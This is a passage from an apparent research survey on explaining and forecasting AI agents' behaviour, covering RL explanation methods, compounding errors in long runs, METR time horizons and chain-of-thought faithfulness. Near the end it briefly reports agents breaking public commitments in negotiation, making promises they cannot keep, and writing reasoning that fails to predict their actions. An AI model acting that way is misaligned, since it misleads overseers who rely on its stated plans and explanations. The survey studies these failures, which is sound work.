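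HIGHLIGHTS relies on the agent's own Q-values, and Amir and Amir warn that a poor agent may not recognise the states that people would consider important. For example, the delivery robot that waits only for flashing lights drives into an unlit box. If it treats the box as empty floor, its Q-values there won't reflect the danger of driving on, so the state gets a low importance score and the video is likely to leave out the collision.

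Rare failures are also easy to miss. A failure that occurs in one game in a hundred has a 61% chance of never occurring in 50 simulated games. If a clip does show the failure, the viewer can't tell whether it happens in 1% of games or in half of them. Amir and Amir recommend that summaries also convey how likely each situation is.

Changing the selection rule can help with some of these problems. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents of very different ability may act alike in the states that HIGHLIGHTS selects, and instead summarises the states where they disagree. Frost and colleagues guided an agent into more varied states that it hadn't seen in training and showed participants what it did there, which improved their performance on one of two tasks.

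Short clips can also separate decisions that depend on each other. A HIGHLIGHTS clip begins about 30 steps before the important moment, so if the agent picks up a key 100 steps before it reaches the door, the two events can't appear in the same clip. Saulières describes an alternative that summarises a policy as landmarks the agent tries to reach and shows which come before others. Such a summary could at least show that the agent gets the key before it goes through the door.

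### Contrasts between expected consequences

Instead of choosing clips, a program can compare what the agent expects to happen with what would happen under an alternative. van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, developed a method for questions such as why an agent goes up and then right instead of right and then up. It needs the agent's Q-values, a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action, and classifiers that translate states into terms people understand. It works in three steps:

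1. The program builds an alternative policy by raising the values of the actions in the user's question. This bonus fades with distance from the current state, so the alternative gradually returns to the agent's usual behaviour.
2. It simulates both policies for a set number of steps.
3. It lists the situations and outcomes that occur under one policy but not the other, such as entering a forest or meeting a monster.

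This method can reveal some dependencies. If a user asks why the maze agent fetches the key instead of walking past it, the answer can include going through the door, because the agent does that only in the run where it fetches the key. But the user has to think to ask about the key.

The evidence for the method is a pilot study of preferences. Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations for a simple grid world and asked which one better helped them understand the agent. Participants tended to favour explanations that covered the whole policy and gave plenty of information. Van der Waa and colleagues acknowledge that explanations of a single action may have seemed trivial because the best action was usually obvious. They also didn't test whether participants could predict the agent's behaviour.

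A contrast between two routes can leave out an important risk, such as a trap that both routes pass, because it lists only their differences. The simulation may also follow only the most likely result of each action. If an agent has a 2% chance of slipping into a trap at every step, it has a 45% chance of being trapped within 30 steps, but the most likely path doesn't include a trap. Van der Waa and colleagues mention that a program could track the probabilities of many paths instead. The forecast would still depend on the predictive model, whose errors can accumulate over a long simulation much as a surrogate's do.

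### Tracing behaviour to training runs

*Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* (Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) explains a decision by finding the training data that led to it. The paper studies *offline* reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from recorded runs without acting in the environment. The method groups similar runs, or pieces of runs, into clusters and retrains the agent several times, leaving out a different cluster each time. It then selects the cluster whose removal most changes the agent's action in the state being explained. If several clusters tie, it chooses the one whose removal changes the training data least. The explanation consists of that cluster, with a few of its runs as examples.

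Deshmukh and colleagues cut 717 recorded runs of the submarine game Seaquest into 30-step pieces and found eight clusters. Across their three environments, clusters represented behaviours such as refilling oxygen or falling into lava. An explanation that points to these clusters shows where a habit may have come from, but it still concerns one decision. The example runs come from the training data and may not resemble what the agent will do next.

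The method can also miss a cause when two clusters train the agent toward the same behavior, because the agent still takes the same action if only one of them is removed. If removing any single cluster leaves the action unchanged, all the clusters are tied, but the method as described still names one.

In a small study on a grid task, people misidentified the factors behind a decision 30% of the time on average, and Deshmukh and colleagues take this as a reason to use their method. That figure measures human error only if the method's own answers are right. Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the work in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, and had to rebuild much of it because the published code was incomplete. They found that three of the four main claims partly held, but they couldn't support the one based on the human study.

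Later work has extended the idea. In *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) object that a long run may contain several distinct behaviours, so they attribute actions to shorter segments. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) applies data attribution to agents that learn while they act.

*TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) presents a method, also called TREX, that explains results over whole runs instead of a single action. It is for agents that balance several objectives, such as speed and saving energy, and it needs only runs by the trained agent. The method cuts these runs into 20-step segments and clusters them. It then trains models to imitate the agent, one on all the segments and the others with one cluster left out of each, and measures how each omission changes the reward for each objective.

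The table shows the results for a simulated running robot that gives equal weight to speed and energy saving.

| Segments used for training | Speed reward | Energy-saving reward |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Without cluster 0 | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| Without cluster 1 | 2,206 | 2,004 |
| Without cluster 2 | 1,273 | 2,360 |

Videos of cluster 0 show small, slow hops, which fits the rise in speed when TREX leaves it out. Cluster 2 contains long, fast strides, and leaving it out makes the robot slower. Cluster 1 fits less well, because its strides are also faster than the hops in cluster 0, but the robot speeds up without them. Watching a cluster therefore doesn't reliably predict its effect. When speed had three quarters of the weight, leaving out any one of six clusters changed each reward by less than 5%.

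TREX explains the imitator, which may differ considerably from the agent. For a swimming robot that gave most weight to saving energy, the agent's speed reward was 51 and the imitator's was 70. The largest effect the method measured was a drop in the imitator's speed reward from 70 to 50 when a cluster was left out, which is about the same size as the error in copying the agent. Rajapakse and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and suggest improving the imitation.

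The method also removes only one cluster at a time and ignores the order of the segments. If fetching a key and going through a door were in separate clusters, removing either might lower the reward, but the results wouldn't show that one behaviour depends on the other. Testing for that dependence would require removing clusters in combination, and every combination needs another round of training.

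### Causes found by simulating alternatives

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CEMA, a method that looks for causes in the events around a decision. CEMA needs a record of what has happened, a question about an action, a model that can simulate what might happen next, and a list of meaningful features such as "the other car is slowing down". It goes back to a moment before the action and simulates many possible continuations (100 in the experiments). The agent takes the action in some of them but not in others.

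CEMA then produces two kinds of explanation. It finds the action's purpose by comparing average rewards, such as travel time, between simulations with and without the action. It finds what prompted the action by fitting a simple classifier that predicts from the features whether the action occurs, then ranking the features by their weights. In one scenario, a car cuts in front of an autonomous vehicle and slows down to turn right. CEMA's explanation is that the autonomous vehicle changes lanes to reach its goal sooner, because the other car is slowing down.

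CEMA can also answer questions about what would have happened in different circumstances. In another scenario, the autonomous vehicle merges onto a main road without stopping because a car there has stopped to let it in. If a passenger asks what would have happened if the car hadn't stopped, CEMA explains that the vehicle would have slowed down and given way. This answer is more useful for forecasting than a list of the features that affected the decision, because it links a change in circumstances to a change in behaviour.

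Gyevnar and colleagues found that the causes CEMA identified agreed with expert explanations in four driving scenarios, and that it still found the relevant causes with many more vehicles added. They also collected explanations from 54 people and asked another 200 to rate a selection of these alongside CEMA's. CEMA's explanations were rated at least as highly as the human ones. Participants trusted autonomous vehicles slightly more after seeing explanations, which is a benefit only if the vehicles are trustworthy. These tests did not measure whether passengers can predict what the vehicle will do.

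The driving version of CEMA excludes anything more than five seconds from the current moment. This suits scenarios that last only a few seconds, but it would miss a lane change that prepares for an exit a minute later. CEMA can also miss a condition that never varies. If the exit is open in all 100 simulations, that fact can't correlate with the lane change, so it gets no weight even if the lane change would be pointless with the exit closed.

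Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, instead model the planner's own calculation, so that a reward, a state's value or the probability of reaching a state can count as a cause. This kind of analysis could distinguish planner α from planner β. If the reward for A2 in S2 fell to zero, planner α would no longer choose A2 in S1, but planner β still would. The analysis requires knowing the planner's rewards and how actions lead from one state to the next, while CEMA needs only a way to simulate the system. Participants in a user study by Nashed and colleagues preferred these explanations to those from simpler methods, but that doesn't show that they could forecast a run any better.

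## Do language-model agents drift away from the behaviour seen in short tests?

A game-playing agent receives each new screen from the game, but a language-model agent writes much of its own input. Suppose such an agent has to fix a bug in a program. The model reads the request, then writes some reasoning and a command, such as one that opens a file. A surrounding program runs the command and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the whole text again, including its own reasoning and command, and writes the next step. As Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) put it in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, the agent samples its action at turn t from

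π(a_t | x, a_1, …, a_(t−1), o_1, …, o_(t−1)),

where x is the request, the a's are the agent's earlier actions with any reasoning, and the o's are the results.

An early mistake can therefore affect later steps by changing the environment, as when the agent edits the wrong file, and by staying in the text that the model reads. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, point out that covariate shift can occur in both the environment and the text. Repairing one doesn't repair the other. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) notes that if an agent only reconsiders a decision, its changes to the environment remain and can trap it. If the agent only restores the file, its mistaken reasoning remains in the text.

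The interaction history grows at every turn, so an agent that reads all of it never returns to exactly the same state within a run. A ten-turn test contains no fifty-turn histories. An accurate explanation of a decision in that test describes how the agent responds to short histories, which it soon stops receiving in a longer run.

### Where the theory of imitation applies

Developers often train an agent (the student) on recorded runs of a stronger model (the expert). This is behaviour cloning, so the argument about covariate shift applies directly. Lauffer and colleagues converted the runs of software agents into numerical representations and found that the gap between student and expert widened as a run went on. In one run, the student failed to find a bug in its first 29 turns. The expert then took over with the same history, found the bug and fixed it, so the run was still recoverable.

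An agent trained by reinforcement learning learns from its own runs, including the states its mistakes lead to. It has no expert to drift away from, so the bounds on imitation error don't describe its failures. But the bounds still apply to a person who forecasts the agent's long runs from short ones. That forecast can be wrong even if the agent makes no mistakes.

The worst-case bounds also assume that a single error can ruin the rest of a run, but many agents can read an error message, notice what went wrong and try something else. How far an agent drifts therefore depends on whether its earlier mistakes make new ones more likely, and on how often it corrects them.

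### Errors placed in the history

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models get worse during a long task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model first receives a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn it receives one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total.

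Five of the seven models in the first experiment were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with 99% accuracy on every turn would take 69 turns to do the same. The models were also much more accurate when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them, so testing the two skills separately would have overstated their accuracy on the combined task.

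The two likely reasons for the decline were that the text got longer and that it contained the model's own mistakes. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model changed the previous total by the right amount, even if that total was already wrong.

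Even when the whole history was correct, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone has some effect. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect when the history was correct, but even their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in it rose. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. They suggest this happens because models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a list of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total.

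By contrast, the accuracy of Qwen3 "thinking" models, which are trained to reason at length before answering, stayed level at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may direct a model towards solving the task instead of continuing the text, or that the model may treat each turn afresh because its earlier reasoning is no longer in the context. The models' written reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers, which fits the second explanation.

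Simpler remedies had mixed results. Models without this training still deteriorated when prompted to reason step by step. Asking models to recheck their totals helped the Gemma3 family in the early turns, but the extra text soon filled the context and accuracy collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly benefited, and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. Hiding all but the most recent turns helped considerably. This works for a running total because the last answer contains everything the model needs, but hiding a programming agent's early turns might remove the reason it changed a file.

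How the task was divided into turns also affected the results. With the total number of additions held constant, Gemma3 12B did best with either very few or very many words per turn and failed badly in between. Qwen3 32B did worse when the task was split into many simple turns. The two model families shared no common pattern. A tester who used one format could therefore have misjudged how the same model would handle the same additions in another.

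Because the experiment changed only the history, it is good evidence that past errors cause new ones in these models on this task. The evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs that other researchers had annotated, and judged that something like self-conditioning was involved in roughly 48% of failures in ALFWorld (household tasks in text form), 33% in WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 20% in GAIA (questions for a general assistant). An agent that keeps repeating a failed search may be influenced by its earlier attempts, or it may not know what else to try. Lauffer and colleagues found similar loops in open-source programming models, which sometimes read files piece by piece until they ran out of time.

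*When to Intervene?* (2026) studied errors that agents made themselves and often repaired. Among pairs of errors in the same run, agents recovered from the later error 56.8% of the time overall, 76.0% when the two errors were of the same type and 47.5% when they were not. The paper concludes that recovering from one error helps an agent recover from a later one of the same type. This doesn't contradict Sinha and colleagues, whose artificial histories contained uncorrected wrong answers. A history that shows a mistake and its repair may well have the opposite effect from one that shows only the mistake. However, the comparison is observational, and some types of error may be easier to repair.

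### Multiplying success rates

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and every step has to be right, it completes a run of T steps with probability p^T. Sinha and colleagues turn this around to find the longest run that an agent completes with probability s:

T = ln(s) / ln(p).

For s = 50%, a per-step accuracy of 99% gives 69 steps, and 99.9% gives 693. Because a gain of less than one percentage point makes the run ten times as long, they argue that tests of single steps can make progress look slower than it is.

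The formula assumes that p stays constant, that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects an error. It overestimates the chance of success in the running-sum experiment, where accuracy fell along the run, and underestimates it where agents correct their mistakes.

The formula also fails when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent gets 99.9% of steps right on half of its tasks and 95% on the other half. Its average is 97.45%, so the formula gives it a 7.6% chance of completing 100 steps (0.9745^100). But it completes about 90% of the easier tasks and 0.6% of the harder ones, or 46% overall. An estimate based only on average step accuracy is therefore far too low for the easier tasks and too high for the harder ones.

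Most of the evidence on real tasks comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it measures difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions, so a time horizon can't be converted directly into a number of steps, T.

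Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a version of the p^T model fitted METR's early data well. In this version, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a person. Ord reasons that a task is a series of steps, each of which could end the attempt. An agent that succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks would then succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks.

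In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, which has one more parameter, k. For an agent with a 50% horizon of h, the chance of completing a task of length t is

2^(−(t/h)^k).

The failure rate is constant when k = 1, as in Ord's first model, and falls as tasks get longer when k is below 1. Hamilton found that k clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and was about 0.37 for people. The table applies the formula to a horizon of one hour.

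| Length of task | Constant failure rate (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

An agent with k = 0.6 does better on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts, and worse on short ones. This can happen without agents becoming more reliable as they work, because the curve compares tasks of different lengths, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape even if the failure rate within each task is constant. So Hamilton's result is compatible with self-conditioning, in which errors become more frequent within a run.

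METR's data show such a mixture. An agent based on GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate near the horizon therefore doesn't mean that each run has an even chance of success.

Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Increasing a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

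### Horizons of many hours

Sinha and colleagues note that time horizons doubled about every seven months in METR's early data. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. Agents often complete tasks lasting hours, which is strong evidence against any general claim that small errors must soon make an agent fail on long tasks.

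A 50% horizon is less informative about which tasks an agent completes almost every time. If a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a constant failure rate, it succeeds 99% of the time on tasks of up to about 14 minutes. If its success rate instead follows a Weibull curve with k = 0.6, that limit is about 50 seconds. METR fits a logistic curve, which according to Ord gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as the Weibull curve does, although the two fit the data about equally well. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

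The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any individual horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler accounted for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

Performance also depends on the kind of work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from benchmarks with data on how AI is used inside OpenAI and Google. One extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate in September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The comparison uses an extrapolation rather than METR's own measurements, and critics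 have objected that some internal tasks may be impossible. But METR also finds that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. This is a shift in the environment, and it can mislead a forecaster even when an agent's mistakes don't compound.

### Training agents on their own runs

Developers can reduce drift by training an agent on the situations its own actions lead to. In *on-policy distillation*, a student model carries out the task and a stronger teacher scores every piece of text the student writes. In variants of DAgger, the teacher instead supplies the action it would have taken. Researchers have tested both on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems whose solutions can be checked by automatic tests.

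Lauffer and colleagues let the student begin each run and handed control to the expert at a random turn. They kept only the runs that ended in a working repair, and trained the student on the expert's part. This raised the success rate by a relative 14% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 13% for one with 32 billion, compared with training on complete expert runs. Their 32-billion model solved 40.0% of the problems, against 36.4% for an earlier model trained by plain imitation. However, the earlier model's developers had reported 40.2%, so two evaluations of the same model differed by as much as the gain.

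Li and colleagues mixed the two models more finely, choosing at random on each turn whether the student or the teacher acted and increasing the student's share over the course of training. The teacher labelled every state, whichever model was acting. The resulting 4-billion-parameter agent solved 27.3% of the problems and the 8-billion-parameter agent solved 29.8%, which was 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points more than on-policy distillation, the best alternative they trained. On 100 held-out problems from the collection used for training, the agents' gains over that alternative were one and three problems. These models are small, and their scores don't measure the limits of current agents. But the comparisons suggest that part of a cloned agent's weakness comes from the states it trained on, not only from its size.

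*SAGE-OPD* (2026) notes that the teacher model's guidance can also become less reliable once the student model's early errors are part of the history. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) reports that the teacher assigns steadily lower probability to the student's text as a run goes on, and that longer training doesn't fix this.

Agreement between the two models can nevertheless look better late in a run. *ATOD* (2026) measured the gap between the probabilities that teacher and student assigned to the student's text in ALFWorld, and found it consistently larger in early turns than in late ones. Late in a run, both models are reading the same history, which may already contain many errors, so a small gap may mean only that both are continuing a run that has gone wrong. A fidelity score based on step-by-step agreement could therefore improve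 as the run got worse.

Several methods from 2026 judge a teacher model's correction by what the student model does afterwards. *Teacher-Student Gaps Are Not Enough* (2026) finds that moving closer to the teacher doesn't necessarily help the student, and gives extra weight to turns where the teacher's action improves the student's final result. *Look Ahead Before You Distill* (2026) lets the teacher act briefly where the two models disagree most, then lets the student continue and checks whether its later behaviour moves towards what the teacher prefers. It reports consistent gains on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks. Both methods require running the student onwards to measure the value of a single step.

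Another approach makes errors easier to undo. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves matching copies of the agent's text and environment, so that the agent can return to an earlier point and retry using information from the failed attempt. This raised success rates on long engineering assignments, but it can't undo actions outside the saved environment, such as an email already sent.

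### Fewer failures do not make a run easier to forecast

An agent's failure rate is different from the error rate of a person predicting its actions. Suppose a person who has read explanations of an agent's early decisions can predict 95% of its actions. If errors are independent, the person predicts an entire run of 20 actions correctly 36% of the time. If the agent improves enough to complete tasks of 200 actions, the chance of predicting a whole run falls to about 0.004%, even though the agent fails less often. Many of the wrong predictions will be harmless, such as getting the order in which the agent opens two files wrong, but the explanations don't show which ones.

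Greater reliability does make an agent's success easier to predict. If an agent completes 99% of tasks of a certain kind, it will probably complete the next one. This prediction comes from counting past results and needs no explanation of any decision. It covers only the result, not which files the agent will change or which commands it will run.

In *When to Intervene?*, agents recovered from an average of 71.9% of their errors in successful runs and 37.8% in unsuccessful ones. When an agent succeeds by repairing its mistakes, its course depends on which mistakes it makes. A short test without errors contains no examples of recovery, and they become rarer as agents improve. On some tasks, GPT-5 succeeded in some runs and failed in others, and an explanation of what those runs have in common can't account for their different outcomes.

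Short tests are sometimes a good guide to later behaviour. The Qwen3 thinking models added numbers as accurately after 99 wrong answers as after 99 correct ones, so on that task their accuracy with a clean history predicted their accuracy with a bad one. Sinha and colleagues could establish this only by giving the models long histories with errors in them, because most of the models that later deteriorated were also almost perfect on the first turn.

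## Does the reasoning an agent writes at each step predict the rest of its run?

Language-model agents usually write some reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before each action. The people who supervise an agent can read this text as an explanation of each step, and many researchers treat it as one. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of recent papers that use chains of thought (244 out of 1,000) also present them as a way to make a model interpretable. Among papers on autonomous systems, the figure was 17 out of 27.

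### Faithful explanations and predictive ones

An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what caused the action. It has *counterfactual simulatability* if it lets a reader predict what the model would do with a changed input.

An explanation can be faithful or predictive without being both. Suppose the delivery robot that waits only for flashing lights could write down its reasons, and every trolley in its building has such a light. If it wrote "I'm waiting because something is in the way", the explanation would be unfaithful, but readers would still predict the robot's behaviour correctly until somebody left an unlit box on the floor. "I'm waiting because a light is flashing" would be faithful, but it wouldn't help anyone predict which lane the robot will take afterwards.

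Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) were the first to test the counterfactual simulatability of free-form written explanations, in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* They asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It said yes, and explained that for religious reasons, people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to get there too, but when asked, it said it wasn't.

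For each explanation, Chen and colleagues had language models write ten related questions. People then used the explanation to infer how the model that wrote it would answer each question, or marked the answer as impossible to infer. *Precision* is the share of inferred answers that matched the model's actual answers. The table shows the results for yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning.

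| Model | Reasoning written before the answer | Explanation written after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 77.3% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4 | 81.1% | 83.9% |

Chen and colleagues expected reasoning written before the answer to be more precise, because the answer depends on it, but found no clear difference. Precision also had almost no correlation with how plausible people found an explanation (0.012), so a convincing explanation was no more likely than an unconvincing one to lead to correct predictions.

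These models are now old, and the test had no comparison group. Someone who saw only the original answer might have predicted many of the other answers correctly without any explanation.

### Recent results on both sides

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added the missing comparison. They showed a predictor, which was another language model, how a model had answered one question and asked how it would answer a similar one. The predictor made one guess without the model's explanation and one with it. The measure of success is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

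gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%.

One study tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave. The paired questions usually differed in one or two features, such as the patient's age. Explanations made every model's answers easier to predict, with gains of 11% to 37%. In absolute terms, prediction accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations of the same answer by models from other families, but the difference in gain was only 2 to 4 points. This suggests that self-explanations contain some information that an outside observer can't work out from the answer.

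However, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight on and explained that, when the numbers were equal, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Gains also varied with the subject, from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes.

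Mayne and colleagues also cite *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) as a positive result. The paper tested both people and language models as predictors.

Behaviour with less obvious causes is harder to explain. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) searched model responses for unexpected behaviour and edited the prompts to find its causes. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread the code for a short random number generator in 26 of 30 attempts when the parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

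Karvonen and colleagues then asked other models to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Three tools that interpret a model's internal activations gave no improvement over reading the conversation alone. Training a model to predict how edits affect its own behaviour did improve its predictions, including on new kinds of prompts. Training it to explain its behaviour in words gave weaker, mixed results. Many causes of reasoning models' behaviour were hard to predict even with the chain of thought visible.

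Karvonen and colleagues also warn against relying on tests that plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the model's explanation accounts for it. They cite a method that gained 35 percentage points in that setting but only 2 on more general questions.

The positive and negative results are compatible. A decision about a patient with nine listed features may depend on two or three of them, which a model can easily name, but neither the model nor a reader is likely to think of the effect of a parameter's name on a coding error. Both groups of studies tested predictions of a single response, not a run.

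### Do agents do what they write?

The reasoning an agent writes usually predicts its next action. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language models play poker and compared each model's stated decision with its move. When models stated their decision on a separate labelled line, the two differed in only 0.7% to 1.8% of cases. When a program instead searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise", the apparent mismatch was 22% to 26%, mostly because the reasoning mentioned several possible moves and the program picked the wrong one. Some reports of agents contradicting themselves may therefore reflect errors in reading the text.

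Wang found a larger gap between the reasoning and the stated decision. In one poker hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated a 42% chance of winning and calculated that it needed only 16.7% to break even. It correctly stated a rule under which it should raise, then decided to call. Such departures from its own rule made up a third of its classifiable errors, and in 99.5% of them it chose a more cautious move than the rule required. Someone who predicted this model's moves from its stated rule would therefore expect it to be bolder than it is. When told to apply the rule mechanically, the model departed from it in 6.8% of decisions, down from 13.9%. For DeepSeek-Reasoner, these departures made up only 8% of classifiable errors, so a correction that works for one model may not work for another.

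*From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compares whether models recognise that a task needs an external tool with whether they call the tool. In one model without a separate thinking stage, recognising the need but not calling the tool was about 43 percentage points more common than calling it without recognising the need. In the version that thinks first, the difference was 2 points.

Written reasoning can also steer the action that follows it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) took the beginning of an agent's reasoning from one decision in a grid world and inserted it into another. The agent then acted in line with the inserted reasoning. However, changes in the agent's beliefs about the grid didn't consistently explain changes in its preferred action. All three of these studies concern one decision at a time.

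### Plans that agents leave behind

Plans cover a whole run, and the evidence that agents follow them is weaker. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 complete runs of a programming agent based on four models. The standard instructions gave the agent a four-part plan: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the bug, and check the fix. They classified each action to see which parts the agent carried out and in what order.

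GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easy problems and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. Devstral-small generally carried out all four parts of the plan in order but added others. When the plan put the fix before the reproduction test, Devstral-small still tended to write the test first. Both models were partly following habits from training, so a forecast based on their instructions would have gotten some steps wrong. Departing from the plan wasn't always a mistake, since some agents failed with a plan after writing a faulty reproduction test but solved the same problems without a plan.

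The agents in that study received their plan from the developers, and they might follow their own plans more closely. However, in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 11.5% of users' failure reports concerned an agent that departed from the expected course, such as a plan it had agreed with the user. This is a share of reported failures, so it doesn't show how often agents abandon plans.

*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a paper on negotiation between agents, defines "agreement abandonment" as breaking a public commitment without first withdrawing or revising it. In its example, an agent announces that it will take four units of silicon and no fibre. After another agent plans around this, the first takes the four units of silicon and also six units of fibre.

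*Empty Commitments* (2026) discusses agents that promise to do something later, such as report back when a test finishes, although they may have no means of acting before the user's next message. If a suitable tool exists and the agent uses it in the same turn, for example to schedule the task, the paper calls the promise "anchored". A scheduled task is better evidence of what will happen than the promise alone, and readers can easily check for one.

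An agent trying to follow a plan can also do something the plan's author didn't expect. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which one model, the planner, sets sub-goals and another, the actor, carries them out. In a box-pushing puzzle, the plan was to push a box right and then up. The actor misjudged the box's position as one column further right than it was, pushed right twice, and made the puzzle unsolvable.

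The researchers had both models describe the puzzle. The descriptions contradicted each other at least once in 85% of failed runs, while the actor departed from its sub-goal in 31%. Contradictions were also common in runs where the actor pursued every sub-goal, so the 85% alone doesn't show that they cause failure. Better evidence is that one pair's success rate rose from 47% to 84% when the researchers gave both models the puzzle's true state, though some of that gain may come from better information instead of better agreement. A person who read only the planner's reasoning would have known the plan but not what the actor was about to do.

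### Does early reasoning predict how a run ends?

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, asked agents doing online research to score their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. They measured how well these scores separated successful runs from failed ones by calculating the probability that a randomly chosen successful run has a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

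Stated confidence scored 0.85 at the last step. Halfway through the run, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on the model's word probabilities scored above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, every measure was still below 0.70.

The main reason seems to be that agents often change direction. One agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched first for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for Nobel laureates' teachers, then combined the two, while its confidence fell from 70% to 55%. The combined search led to the right person, and its confidence rose to 95%. The early scores were about searches the agent later gave up.

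On the benchmark this question came from, 87% of runs contained at least one such switch, and the average was 8.5 per run, or roughly one every four steps. The correlation between confidence and success was less than 0.15 in the five steps before the last switch, and between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it.

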